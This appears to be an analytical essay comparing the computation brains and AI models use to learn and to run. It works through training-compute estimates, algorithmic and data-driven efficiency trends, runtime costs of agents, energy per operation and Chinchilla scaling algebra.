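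Epoch estimates that GPT-2 took 1.9e21 FLOP to train and GPT-4 took 2.1e25, an increase of about 10,000 times over two generations. Another increase of that size would bring GPT-6 to roughly 1e29 FLOP. A human lifetime of learning takes about 1e24 FLOP, so if GPT-6 were as capable as a person, it would have used about 100,000 times as much computation to learn.

The result depends on an assumption about GPT-6, and the two texts make different ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that it would be as capable as a human. Davidson and colleagues suppose that each of its computations would be as useful as one of the brain's, and they call their result a rough estimate. Neither text gives evidence that a model would need 1e29 FLOP to match a person rather than 1e27 or 1e31. MacAskill and Moorhouse also state the result in the present tense, about language models in general, and only a footnote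 explains that it concerns a future model.

The pattern behind the 1e29 figure no longer holds. Each GPT model up to GPT-4 was about 100 times larger than the one before, and a GPT-5 on that trend would have needed 1e27 FLOP for pretraining, according to the newsletter Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. OpenAI instead trained GPT-5 with less computation than it used for GPT-4.5. Outsiders therefore can't infer GPT-6 Astra's training compute from its name.

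The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP. Newer estimates are more speculative. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong essay by Vladimir Nesov, suggests 1.3e27 FLOP for a 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. A comment on *My picture of the present in AI*, also on LessWrong, derives that figure from hardware. About 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips can do 4e20 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, and three months at 40% of that speed gives 1.3e27 FLOP. The method is sound, but the number of chips and the length of the run are guesses.

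Nesov expects the largest runs to reach 2e28 FLOP in 2028 and 2.2e29 FLOP only in 2031. That seems more realistic than an early GPT-6 trained with 1e29 FLOP. The largest known AI data centre has computing capacity equal to 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At the speed assumed for Mythos 5, the whole site would need more than two and a half years to do 1e29 FLOP.

### Which model equals a person

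The following table shows the gap for each model, assuming that model performs as well as a person. The human figure is 1e24 FLOP throughout.

| If this model equals a person | Training compute | The brain learns with |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7e24 FLOP | 10 times less |
| GPT-4 | 2.1e25 FLOP | 20 times less |
| Grok 4 | about 5e26 FLOP | 500 times less |
| The largest model of 2026 (Nesov) | about 1.3e27 FLOP | 1,300 times less |
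| The largest model of 2028 (Nesov) | about 2e28 FLOP | 20,000 times less |
| A future model of the size assumed for GPT-6 | 1e29 FLOP | 100,000 times less |

The choice of model changes the answer by four orders of magnitude. Given Carlsmith's range for the brain, the value in every row could also be 100 times higher or lower, so the Grok 4 value could be anything from 5 to 50,000.

The gap can be narrowed down for particular tasks. GPT-6 Astra learns the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 in about as many moves as people do. If it took a few times 1e27 FLOP to train, the gap for that skill is at most a factor of a few thousand, and probably much smaller, since the same run also taught the model chemistry, law and French. For something no present model can do, such as a year of research without supervision, the gap for present software is larger than any existing run implies, and nobody knows by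 how much. It could be a factor of 100,000, but that figure comes from extrapolating a trend in model size, and no one has confirmed it by comparing a model's learning with a person's.

### Bees, ravens and networks

A second comparison uses a similar calculation for other animals. It multiplies the number of synapses in an animal's brain by an assumed 100 signals per synapse per second, and by the number of seconds the animal takes to grow up. A honey bee has about a billion synapses and matures in about a million seconds, which gives 1e17 operations. Counting each operation as one FLOP allows brains to be compared with neural networks. The table below estimates capacity using 5 bits per synapse and the usual storage size for each network parameter. It estimates data using the flow of information from an animal's senses, mainly its eyes, and 4 bits per token of text.

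| Learner | Computation for learning | Capacity | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 1e11 | 5e4 bits | 1e8 bits |
| Honey bee | 1e17 | 5e9 bits | 1e12 bits |
| AlexNet | 5e17 | 2e9 bits | 2e10 bits |
| Lizard | 1e19 | 5e10 bits | 1e13 bits |
| Cat | 2e21 | 6e12 bits | 2e13 bits |
| Raven | 2e22 | 1e13 bits | 1e14 bits |
| GPT-3 | 3e23 | 3e12 bits | 1e12 bits |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1e25 | 1e13 bits | 1e14 bits |
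| Human, to age 30 | 2e25 | 1e15 bits | 1e16 bits |

The human figure is 20 times the usual estimate of 1e24 because it is based on 100 signals a second, which is near the most a synapse can handle. The average is closer to one a second. At that rate, the figure for every brain in the table drops by a factor of 100, and the human figure becomes 2e23. The animals stay in the same order but all move down relative to the networks.

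Among the brains, more computation goes with what most people would call more intelligence. But capacity and data rise along with computation, so any of the three could be responsible. One awkward case is the long-finned pilot whale, which has more than twice as many neurons in its cortex as a person. It matures sooner, but the formula would still place it close to people, and it has no technology.

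The table is more useful as a check on the 100,000-fold claim. If networks needed 100,000 times as much computation as brains for the same ability, AlexNet would match an animal at 5e12, much closer to the roundworm than to the bee. Yet AlexNet can sort photographs into a thousand categories. GPT-3 would rank slightly below a lizard, which may be fair for catching insects, something GPT-3 cannot do, but badly understates its command of language. For vision and language, the networks look roughly as efficient as brains if we assume brains send 100 signals a second, or perhaps 100 times less efficient if we assume one.

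Some of this is because AlexNet is narrow. It used all its computation to learn a single skill, while a bee also flies, finds its way home and learns which flowers to visit. A fair test would need a network with an animal's whole range of abilities. OpenAI's VPT may come closest among well-documented systems. It learned to play Minecraft from 70,000 hours of video, and it can move around a three-dimensional world and make diamond tools. Training it took about 5e22 FLOP, which is between the figures for the raven and the human. No one knows whether a raven could learn to do the same with suitable teaching, or what the ratio of computation would be at equal ability.

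### How fast AI's side of the ratio falls

The ratio also depends on the date, because better software lets developers reach a given level of performance with less computation each year. Ho collected the published estimates of this rate. Ho and colleagues (2024) found that the computation needed for a given level of language modelling fell by a factor of 3 a year, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 64. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) also found a factor of 3, with an interval from 2 to 40, while Scher (2025) estimated about 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Ho's own best guess is a factor of 10 a year, and he gives an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50.

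AI would close a gap of 5 orders of magnitude in five years if it improved tenfold a year, in nearly 17 years at twofold and in about three at fiftyfold. It would close a 1,300-fold gap in about three years at Ho's central rate. Uncertainty about the rate therefore matters nearly as much as uncertainty about the gap.

These estimates vary so much partly because the methods are fragile. One approach is to pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less and less computation, and draw a line through them. There are often only a few such models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the computation. Taken literally, that is a fivefold gain in a month, which would compound to about 240-million-fold in a year. Another approach is to fit a statistical model to many systems at once, which usually means assuming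 that every company's software is equally good at any given date. Ho made that assumption in earlier work and now calls it clearly false.

Direct comparisons of small models give slower rates. The programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73 of computing, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes guesses that this 600-fold saving combines a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from using the chips better and 8 from better data. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of FLOP, by a combined factor of 40 in seven years, or 1.7 a year. OpenAI found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less computation after seven years, which is also a factor of 1.7 a year.

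### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced the gains in training efficiency. They wrote each gain as a function f(C). If the old method needs C FLOP to reach a given level of performance, the new one needs C/f(C). Most earlier work had assumed that f is constant, so that an invention that halves the computation needed to train a small model also halves it for a large one.

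They began by removing modern improvements from a small language model one at a time and measuring how much longer it took to learn. Most of the improvements gave less than a twofold gain each. Together, including the change of architecture described below, they made training 7.9 times as efficient, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Allowing for mixtures of experts, better text and better ways of dividing text into tokens brought the total gain at small scale to 76-fold. Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023.

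Two changes could account for most of the missing gains, because they help more as computation increases. One was the move from the LSTM, a network that reads text in order and keeps a running summary, to the Transformer, where each token can draw directly on all earlier tokens. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both at several sizes, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. If the two curves are extended to 2023 budgets of about 1.3e22 FLOP, the Transformer would be 352 times as efficient.

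The other change corrected the rule for dividing computation between parameters and data. Developers who followed a 2020 scaling law would have made their models too large and trained them on too little text. Under a 2022 law, known as Chinchilla, model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. The error made little difference in small models but mattered more as models grew, and correcting it produced a gain of 3.7 times at the 2023 budget. Everything else contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplying all the gains together gives about 3,360, or 2.1 times a year, and the two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

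The main weakness is how far the curves are extrapolated. The experiments used models of 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and Ho, discussing an earlier version of the paper, points out that the LSTM runs stayed below 1e17 FLOP. A slight error in a line's slope becomes a large error when the line is extended by five orders of magnitude. The total is also a factor of 6.5 below the 22,000 it is meant to explain. The finding that the Transformer's advantage grows is much more reliable than the figure of 352.

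If the finding holds, a rate of progress is meaningful only relative to a stated baseline. Suppose developers keep training the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer, with more computation every year and no new ideas. Its efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, because the gap between the two designs widens as computation increases. But it remains twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer throughout, because of the mixture of experts.

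The same goes for the brain. Nobody has measured how people's performance would change with a brain a hundred times larger or a lifetime a hundred times longer, so we have no reason to expect a single ratio between brain and network at every level of ability. The gap widens as tasks get harder if the brain's learning improves faster with computation than the Transformer's does, and shrinks if it improves more slowly. Years of rapid progress relative to the LSTM also don't show that today's networks are getting closer to the brain.

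### Better data instead of better learning

Much of what people call algorithmic progress may be progress in data. Ho leans towards this view, partly because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have rather similar designs despite being released almost six years apart. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. Their training text differs much more than their designs. Developers used to train models on web pages more or less as they found them, but now they filter the text heavily, generate some of it with other models and pay experts to write some.

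Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by experiment. They took one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two, with up to 1e19 FLOP. On a set of ten fairly easy tests, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text was equivalent to using 12.0 times as much computation. Switching from GPT-2's recipe to the 2025 recipe was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much. Changing both gave a factor of 15 over the six years, or 1.57 a year, which is about a third of the product of the two separate factors. Gundlach and colleagues had found the same kind of shortfall when they combined improvements.

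Results from small models probably overstate how much of the gain comes from data. Small models have limited capacity, so careful filtering helps them most, while large models can learn from a lot of mediocre text and need the quantity. Patel and Han also think that better recipes helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, because they kept the runs from breaking down partway. That benefit does not show up as a saving at 1e19 FLOP. The choice of tests matters too, since text selected for its educational value prepares models well for multiple-choice questions. Still, the experimental result is close to Byrnes's guess of 8 for data and 5 for algorithms.

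The training compute ratio therefore measures a learner together with its teaching material. A factor of 12 from better text closes about one of the supposed five orders of magnitude without changing how the network learns, so AI could match the brain's total for learning and still have a worse learning algorithm. The human figure also depends on teaching. A brain uses about the same computation per second in a good lesson as it does waiting in a queue, so a well-taught child reaches a given level in mathematics with fewer FLOP than a badly taught one. Comparing the algorithms alone would require giving both learners the same material, and even the BabyLM competition does that only for the words.

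Some of the saving also comes from computation that human brains have already done. Ho mentions that the data supplier Surge AI had revenue of over $1 billion. At $100 an hour, $1 billion would buy 10 million hours of experts' time. If their brains run at 1e15 FLOP/s, they would do 3.6e25 FLOP in those hours, nearly four times what DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main training run took. Estimates of training compute don't include this work, so a model that learns from it looks more efficient than it would if it had to discover the same things itself.

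Gains from choosing better text must eventually run out. Most of the collections Patel and Han compared were selected from the same crawl of the web, and once developers have picked out the best pages, picking again adds little. Synthetic data might extend these gains, but Patel and Han did not test it in their experiment.

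## Computation needed to think once trained

A company trains a model once but pays to run it every time somebody uses it. Writers use the term runtime efficiency for four quantities that can differ enormously:

- Computation per token is the FLOP a model needs to read or write one token, about 2 × active parameters.
- Computation per finished task is all the FLOP a system spends before it delivers one correct result, including its reasoning, discarded drafts and failed attempts.
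- Computation per second of human-equivalent thought is the computation per finished task divided by the number of seconds a person needs for the same task.
- Speed is how much clock time the system takes.

The earlier figure of 1e12 FLOP/s for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is its computation per token multiplied by ten tokens a second. Comparing that with Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain is fair only if ten tokens of output accomplish as much as one second of a person's thought. That may be true for conversation, but it often doesn't hold for hard problems.

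### From one token to one correct answer

Suppose a person solves a puzzle in one minute, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempts it 32 times, reasoning for 20,000 tokens per attempt, and submits its most common answer, which is right half the time.

| | Computation |
|---|---|
| One token | 1e11 FLOP |
| One attempt | 2e15 FLOP |
| 32 attempts | 6e16 FLOP |
| One correct answer | 1.3e17 FLOP |
| A person thinking for one minute | 6e16 FLOP |

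While the model writes, each attempt uses about a thousandth of the brain's computation per second, but getting a correct answer takes twice as much computation as the person used. Dividing that total by the person's 60 seconds gives 2e15 FLOP per second of human-equivalent thought, about 2,000 times the rate at which a single attempt runs.

A system can be much faster than a person and still use more computation on each task, because it can make several attempts at once. At ten tokens a second, one attempt takes 33 minutes. Making the 32 attempts one after another would take almost 18 hours. Making them all at the same time would take 33 minutes and use the same total computation.

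Failed attempts waste more computation as tasks get longer. *Agent economics*, an essay that builds on work by the philosopher Toby Ord, considers agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. It assumes that an agent's chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. If that amount is one hour of human work, the agent completes a ten-hour task once in 1,024 attempts. If it has to start from nothing after each failure, each success takes about 10,000 hours' worth of attempts, whereas a person needs ten hours. If a test could confirm each hour's work before the next hour began, the agent would need two attempts per hour of work on average, or 20 hours' worth for the whole task.

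Reliable tests of that kind are hard to find. *SWE-bench Science* (2026) covers 119 programming tasks in science. Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 98% on the public tests, but when private tests were counted too, Kimi K3 solved only 35% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 40%. An agent that relied on the public tests alone would accept more wrong solutions than right ones.

### Fixing software

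Coding agents are the best-measured case, because researchers log the tokens they use. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) summarises a study of eight frontier models, in which coding tasks took about 1,000 times as many tokens as a chat. Token use also varied by up to 30 times between runs of the same task. Most of the tokens are input, because the agent sends the growing record of its work back through the model at every step. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reviews research which found that accuracy is highest at intermediate token use, and that failed attempts use more tokens than successful ones because agents keep reopening files and retrying.

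In the most complete test in *SWE-Cycle* (2026), an agent has to resolve a reported software problem from start to finish. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5, which has about 32 billion active parameters, wrote a median of 10,600 tokens per task and took a median of 28 minutes. Writing that many tokens takes roughly 7e14 FLOP, less than the brain does in one second at 1e15 FLOP/s.

The benchmark's figures cover only what the agent wrote, so we assume it also read 100,000 tokens of code and program output. If the computer caches the results of earlier reading, the model processes each token once, and an attempt takes about 7e15 FLOP. Without a cache, the model reprocesses the tokens in view at each step, so an attempt with 50 steps and an average of 50,000 tokens in view takes 1.6e17 FLOP. The table divides these amounts by the share of tasks that Kimi-K2.5 solved in each of the benchmark's three collections,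 then shows how long a brain would take to do the same amount of computation.

| Collection | Tasks solved | Brain time per solved task, with a cache | Without a cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi | 10.2% | 1 minute | 26 minutes |
| Pro | 1.6% | 7 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| Verified | 0.4% | 30 minutes | 11 hours |

If a programmer needs an hour for such a task, Kimi-K2.5 uses between a fiftieth and 11 times as much computation as the programmer. The lower figures are more realistic because companies use caches, but they leave out the arithmetic that relates each new token to the text before it. Including that arithmetic could make them several times higher. The bottom row is very uncertain because the margin of error on 0.4% is larger than the figure itself. An agent may also solve the same few tasks every time and never solve the rest, however many attempts it gets.

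The success rate affects the result more than model size does. Another model, GLM-5.1, solved 22% of the Verified tasks. Counting failed attempts multiplies the computation per solved task by less than 5 for GLM-5.1, compared with 250 for Kimi-K2.5.

A second estimate starts from prices and has the advantage of using measured human times. METR, which tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord used METR's data to calculate what models cost per hour of human work. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour, roughly what a human engineer costs, on two-hour tasks. xAI's Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour at its cheapest.

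At $2 an hour for a chip that does 4e14 useful FLOP/s, $1 buys 7e17 FLOP. Half the attempts fail, so the cost per success is double the cost per attempt. On that basis, GPT-5 used at most about 5 times the brain's computation on the shorter tasks and 50 times on the longer ones. Grok 4 at its cheapest used at most a sixth of the brain's computation. These are upper limits because part of the price is profit. Ord also suspects that the prices METR assumed for OpenAI's models were several times too high. Still, the same model can go from a few times the brain's computation to tens of times just because the task is longer.

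### Human-level thought on one graphics card

Those figures describe existing software. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) estimates how much computation a human-level system would need once researchers know how to build one and have spent a few years making it efficient. By human-level, Byrnes means able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He gives a 75% chance that one gaming computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end graphics card of the time, could run such a system at human speed.

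Byrnes treats the brain's own computation as an upper limit and starts with the number of signals that cross its synapses each second. Carlsmith had estimated 1e13 to 1e15 by multiplying 1e14 to 1e15 synapses by 0.1 to 1 signals a second. Byrnes lowers the top of the range to 1e14 because he thinks the higher synapse count assumes every neuron has as many connections as the large cells of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal, but Byrnes thinks 1 is enough, since one plausible account of what synapses do requires only simple logical operations such as AND and OR. This gives at most 1e14 FLOP/s, compared with the 8.3e13 an RTX 4090 can do.

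Byrnes considers even this figure conservative, because a programmer could copy the brain's method without copying its wiring. A laptop multiplies two numbers almost instantly, but would take far longer if it had to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same sum. Similarly, the Super Nintendo games console ran at 3 megahertz, and a nearly perfect imitation needed a computer running at 3 gigahertz, while rougher ones ran the same games at 25 megahertz. Byrnes suggests that copying only the method might cut the computation needed by a factor of 100, though he admits he gives no justification for that number.

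The card also has to hold what the system knows. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, while a brain would fill 100 terabytes at one byte per synapse. Byrnes argues that the knowledge itself takes up much less space. He guesses that GPT-3 would compress to 100 gigabytes and that it holds 100 times as much grammar, gossip and general knowledge as any person, so one person's knowledge of that kind would take about 1 gigabyte. Roughly a tenth of the cortex stores it, so the whole cortex might hold 10 gigabytes. The card reads 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could read those 10 gigabytes 100 times a second.

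In 2024, Byrnes raised this limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of people like Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised 9,000 books. He kept his odds the same, but 100 gigabytes doesn't fit on the card, so his case now depends more on his claim that people use very little of what they know at any one moment. If so, the rest could be stored in slower memory. This claim is consistent with how people often need a reminder before they recall something.

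Jacob Cannell, who also writes about brains and AI hardware, objected that a graphics card can't perform the brain's operations efficiently. The card reaches its full speed only on dense matrix multiplication, the multiplication of large, full blocks of numbers. The brain is sparse, since each neuron connects to few of its neighbours and fires rarely. Cannell calculates that filling the gaps with zeros and multiplying those too would take 1e17 FLOP/s. If the card skipped the zeros, it would have to fetch about one byte from memory for each operation, and it can fetch only 1e12 bytes a second. A brain that performs 1e14 operations a second would therefore need 100 cards.

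Running many copies at once, known as batching, would ease the memory limit because one fetch from memory can serve several copies. Batching helps less with a sparse network, because different copies need different connections at any moment.

Cannell's figures apply to a program that keeps a number for every synapse, while Byrnes's apply to a more compact program that nobody has written. Cannell thinks a computer usually has to do more work to use compressed knowledge. Byrnes replies that GPT-3 is compact and still takes little compute to run. At his rate, running a tenth of the cortex for 0.3 seconds takes 3e12 FLOP, and he puts one forward and backward pass through GPT-3 at 3e11, ten times less. The usual formula of 6 × parameters gives 1e12 for the pass, so the difference is closer to threefold. The comparison also assumes that one such pass is worth 0.3 seconds of human thought, and nobody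 knows whether it is.

Judging by current models, Cannell seems to be right that memory runs out before arithmetic. To write ten tokens a second, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs only about 1% of the arithmetic an RTX 4090 can do, but holding its 1.6 terabytes of parameters would take 67 of these cards. Byrnes's estimate of the arithmetic looks reasonable, but the claim that a single card is enough depends on future models needing much less memory.

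### A spider and a chess program

The number of parameters is also a poor guide to what a system can do. *Portia*, a jumping spider that hunts other spiders, plans how to catch its prey and can take an hour to carry out the plan. Its brain is about a million times smaller than a person's. *Headroom for AI development* estimates that 100 million parameters could represent its connections, and that a processor doing 1e9 FLOP/s could run them. An hour's hunt would then take 3.6e12 FLOP, the amount DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses to process 37 tokens, or fewer than 30 words.

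*Portia* therefore counts against the view that planning needs tens of billions of parameters because today's language models have that many. The essay could not cite an AI model of any size that manages comparable tasks in the physical world. But the spider is much weaker evidence about the size a human-level system would need, because it plans for a narrow purpose, may have got most of its method from evolution, and needs no knowledge of chemistry or law.

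A small network can still take a lot of computation to run, as in chess. Byrnes quotes a 2018 remark by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that playing chess much better than a human takes a brain far smaller than an insect's. Byrnes estimates that a network like the one in DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero has fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honey bee has a billion synapses. However, AlphaZero applied most of its network's parameters to each of the 64 squares and examined about 60,000 positions a second. That comes to a few times 1e14 FLOP/s, not far below the usual figure for a human brain.

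### Why energy is a further quantity

The brain runs on about 20 watts, which people often cite as proof of its efficiency. The energy a task uses is the number of operations it takes multiplied by the energy per operation. The number of operations depends mainly on the software, while the energy per operation depends on the hardware. A better chip can therefore halve a model's electricity use without changing the computation it performs.

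The brain's advantage over AI chips in energy efficiency depends on the same uncertain estimate of its computing rate as its runtime figure. If the brain does 1e15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, it gets 5e13 FLOP per joule. An Nvidia H100 that does 4e14 useful FLOP/s on 700 watts gets about 6e11, roughly 90 times less. With Byrnes's figure of 1e14 FLOP/s for the brain, the advantage falls to about 9 times. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) counts signals through synapses instead of FLOP and gets 3.5e12 to 3.5e13 per joule for the brain. Most of the 170 AI chips in the survey it uses fall below that range, though a few that use numbers with very few bits come close to its lower end or exceed it.

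Comparing energy use per word changes the result. People speak at about 200 words a minute, so at 20 watts the brain uses 6 joules a word. Olin-Ammentorp found that 12 language models used clearly less than that on H100 and B200 chips, even allowing two tokens per word. But a person who speaks a sentence has usually done the thinking behind it as well. If a model uses 1 joule a word and writes 20 words of reasoning for each word of its answer, it uses 21 joules per word of answer.

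The models' low figures also depend on batching. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token roughly as (mb + k)/b, where b is the number of requests the chip handles together, m is the energy each request adds, and k is the energy needed to load the model's parameters. Serving 100 users together reduces each user's share of k to a hundredth, though everyone waits longer for the next word. A brain serves only one person and is efficient without batching. A household robot with its own chip would also have to run without the savings a data centre gets from its many users.

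Energy matters less for the cost of AI than these ratios suggest. Byrnes points out that a machine with 1,000 times the brain's power consumption would use 20 kilowatts, which would cost about $2 an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. The chips would probably cost more than the electricity.

### What falling prices show

Companies publish prices more often than FLOP, so most evidence about trends in runtime efficiency comes from prices. The price of a token for a fixed level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. The rate of decline depends heavily on the level of performance and the test.

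Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower fall across the whole market. He collected 21,024 posted prices and estimated each model's ability from its benchmark scores. At equal ability, the price per token fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a wide margin of error. The whole fall came from new models that were more capable at similar prices, since the average posted price rose slightly. This adjusted price did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. Zhu tracks the typical price, while Epoch tracks the cheapest model that reaches a given score, which helps explain why their rates are so different.

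A cheaper token doesn't guarantee a cheaper answer, because the newer model may write far more tokens. The steepest well-documented fall in the cost of answers is in *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), an Epoch AI report written with Luke Emberson. It tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that this cost fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% at $0.30 a question. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same at $0.0004.

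At the chip price used above, $0.0004 buys about 3e14 FLOP, which a brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s does in 0.3 seconds. A scientist who spends one minute on a question uses 200 times as much. So on short exam questions, a cheap model needs far less computation than a person, both per second and for the whole task, unless OpenAI sells it at a heavy loss.

Evidence for longer work is mixed. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* reports that costs on WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks, fell even faster than Epoch found. The lowest cost of matching GPT-4's 2023 score there fell from about $0.60 to $0.0014. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task across the market, but his estimates were too uncertain to show whether it rose or fell. He had only one measurement of how many tokens each model used, from summer 2026, and applied it to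 every earlier month. His data covered 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's list of cheapest options, so they can't test Epoch's result.

Ord's figures suggest that, for the most capable agents, the cost of doing work that would take a human an hour has been rising. This is compatible with Epoch's finding, because Ord looks at longer and harder tasks as models become able to do them, while Epoch holds performance fixed. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* responds to Ord that capabilities that are expensive when they first appear soon become cheaper. Forecasters who want to know when AI can do a year-long project cheaply need both trends, but they have much better data on exam questions than on projects.

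These prices measure computation only indirectly, because they also depend on the cost of each FLOP, how fully the company uses its chips, and its profit margin. Competition can halve a price without reducing the computation a task needs. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. They attributed about a threefold fall a year to better algorithms, after using open models to reduce the effect of profit margins and adjusting for falling hardware prices.

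The timing of the price falls also suggests that they partly reflect shrinking profit margins. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, Epoch found that the cost of a new capability falls by about 66% a quarter at first and 32% after two years. Those rates compound to 75-fold and just under 5-fold a year. One explanation in the report is that the first company to sell a new capability can charge extra until competitors catch up. If so, the slower rate is the better guide to runtime efficiency, though it still includes any contribution from chips.

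## Does learning from less data mean learning with less computation?

The total computation a learner spends on training equals the number of samples it learns from multiplied by the computation it does on each one:

training computation = samples × computation per sample

For brains as well as networks, the total computation used in learning is by definition the number of samples multiplied by the average computation per sample. A learner that needs a tenth of the data therefore saves computation only if it does less than ten times as much computation on each sample.

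DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on about 120,000 times as many words as a person meets, but used only about ten times as much computation, assuming a brain does 1e24 FLOP while meeting 200 million words. On that assumption, the brain does 5e15 FLOP per word, about 13,000 times the model's figure of about 4e11. The older DeepSeek-V3 used about three times as much computation as the brain and trained on 55,000 times as much data, or 74,000 times if the person's 200 million are tokens rather than words.

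The figure of 5e15 FLOP per word counts everything the brain does as computation on words, including walking, dreaming and recognising faces. If only a tenth of the brain's activity goes into learning language, the figure falls to 5e14, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about 100 times as much computation on language as a person does. Counting visual input as data lowers the figure much further. By the age of 12, a child's brain has done about 4e23 FLOP and received visual information equal to 6e14 tokens, which makes 6e8 FLOP per token, or about 1/500 of what the model uses. By this measure, the child has learned from more data than the model. Changing the unit of data moves the number of samples and the computation per sample in opposite directions, so the total computation stays the same.

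One training pass over a token takes 6 FLOP for each of the network's parameters. A developer who wants to get more out of each token can use a larger network, train on the same token several times, or use it to generate new training material. Repetition is the simplest option. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues, which found that training on the same text up to four times is nearly as good as training on fresh text. So a developer can train four times on a quarter of the text and get nearly the same model with the same total computation. This improves sample efficiency fourfold without changing training compute efficiency.

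### How much data a larger network could save

The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, many more than any known model has parameters, and larger networks generally need less data to reach the same error. Size might therefore explain why people need so little data. The Chinchilla scaling law can be used to estimate how much of this efficiency size could explain.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the results:

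error = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra error from having too few parameters, and B/D^b is the extra error from having too little data. A, B, a and b are fitted constants.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the resulting advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters that was trained with the same computation but on only 300 billion tokens, less than a quarter of the data.

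The formula also shows how much data a compute-optimal model could save if it had unlimited parameters. Training takes 6 × N × D FLOP, so on a fixed budget a 1% increase in N means a 1% cut in D. At the best split, the error saved by the extra parameters equals the error added by the lost data:

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The parameter term is therefore b/a times as large as the data term, and the two together come to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. With unlimited parameters, the parameter term disappears. The developer can then reduce the data to a smaller amount, D′, at which the data term alone is as large as the two terms were before:

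B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

Solving for the ratio of old data to new gives:

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

E, A, B and the training budget have all dropped out, so the possible saving is the same for small and large models. Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, a = 0.3392 and b = 0.2849, give a factor of about 8.5. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original results from a published chart and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected constants, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658, give a factor of about 7. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found almost the same constants with three ways of counting parameters.

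The same algebra works for a limited increase in size. The table uses the corrected constants and starts from a compute-optimal model.

| Parameters | Data needed for the same error | Total training computation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as many | 1.7 times less | 1.15 times as much |
| 10 times as many | 3.5 times less | 3 times as much |
| 100 times as many | 5.3 times less | 19 times as much |
| 1,000 times as many | 6.3 times less | 160 times as much |
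| Unlimited | 7.1 times less | Unlimited |

Doubling the size of a compute-optimal network reduces the data it needs by over 40% and increases computation by only 15%. Each further reduction in data requires much more extra computation. If a developer only enlarges the network, learning from less data always takes more computation.

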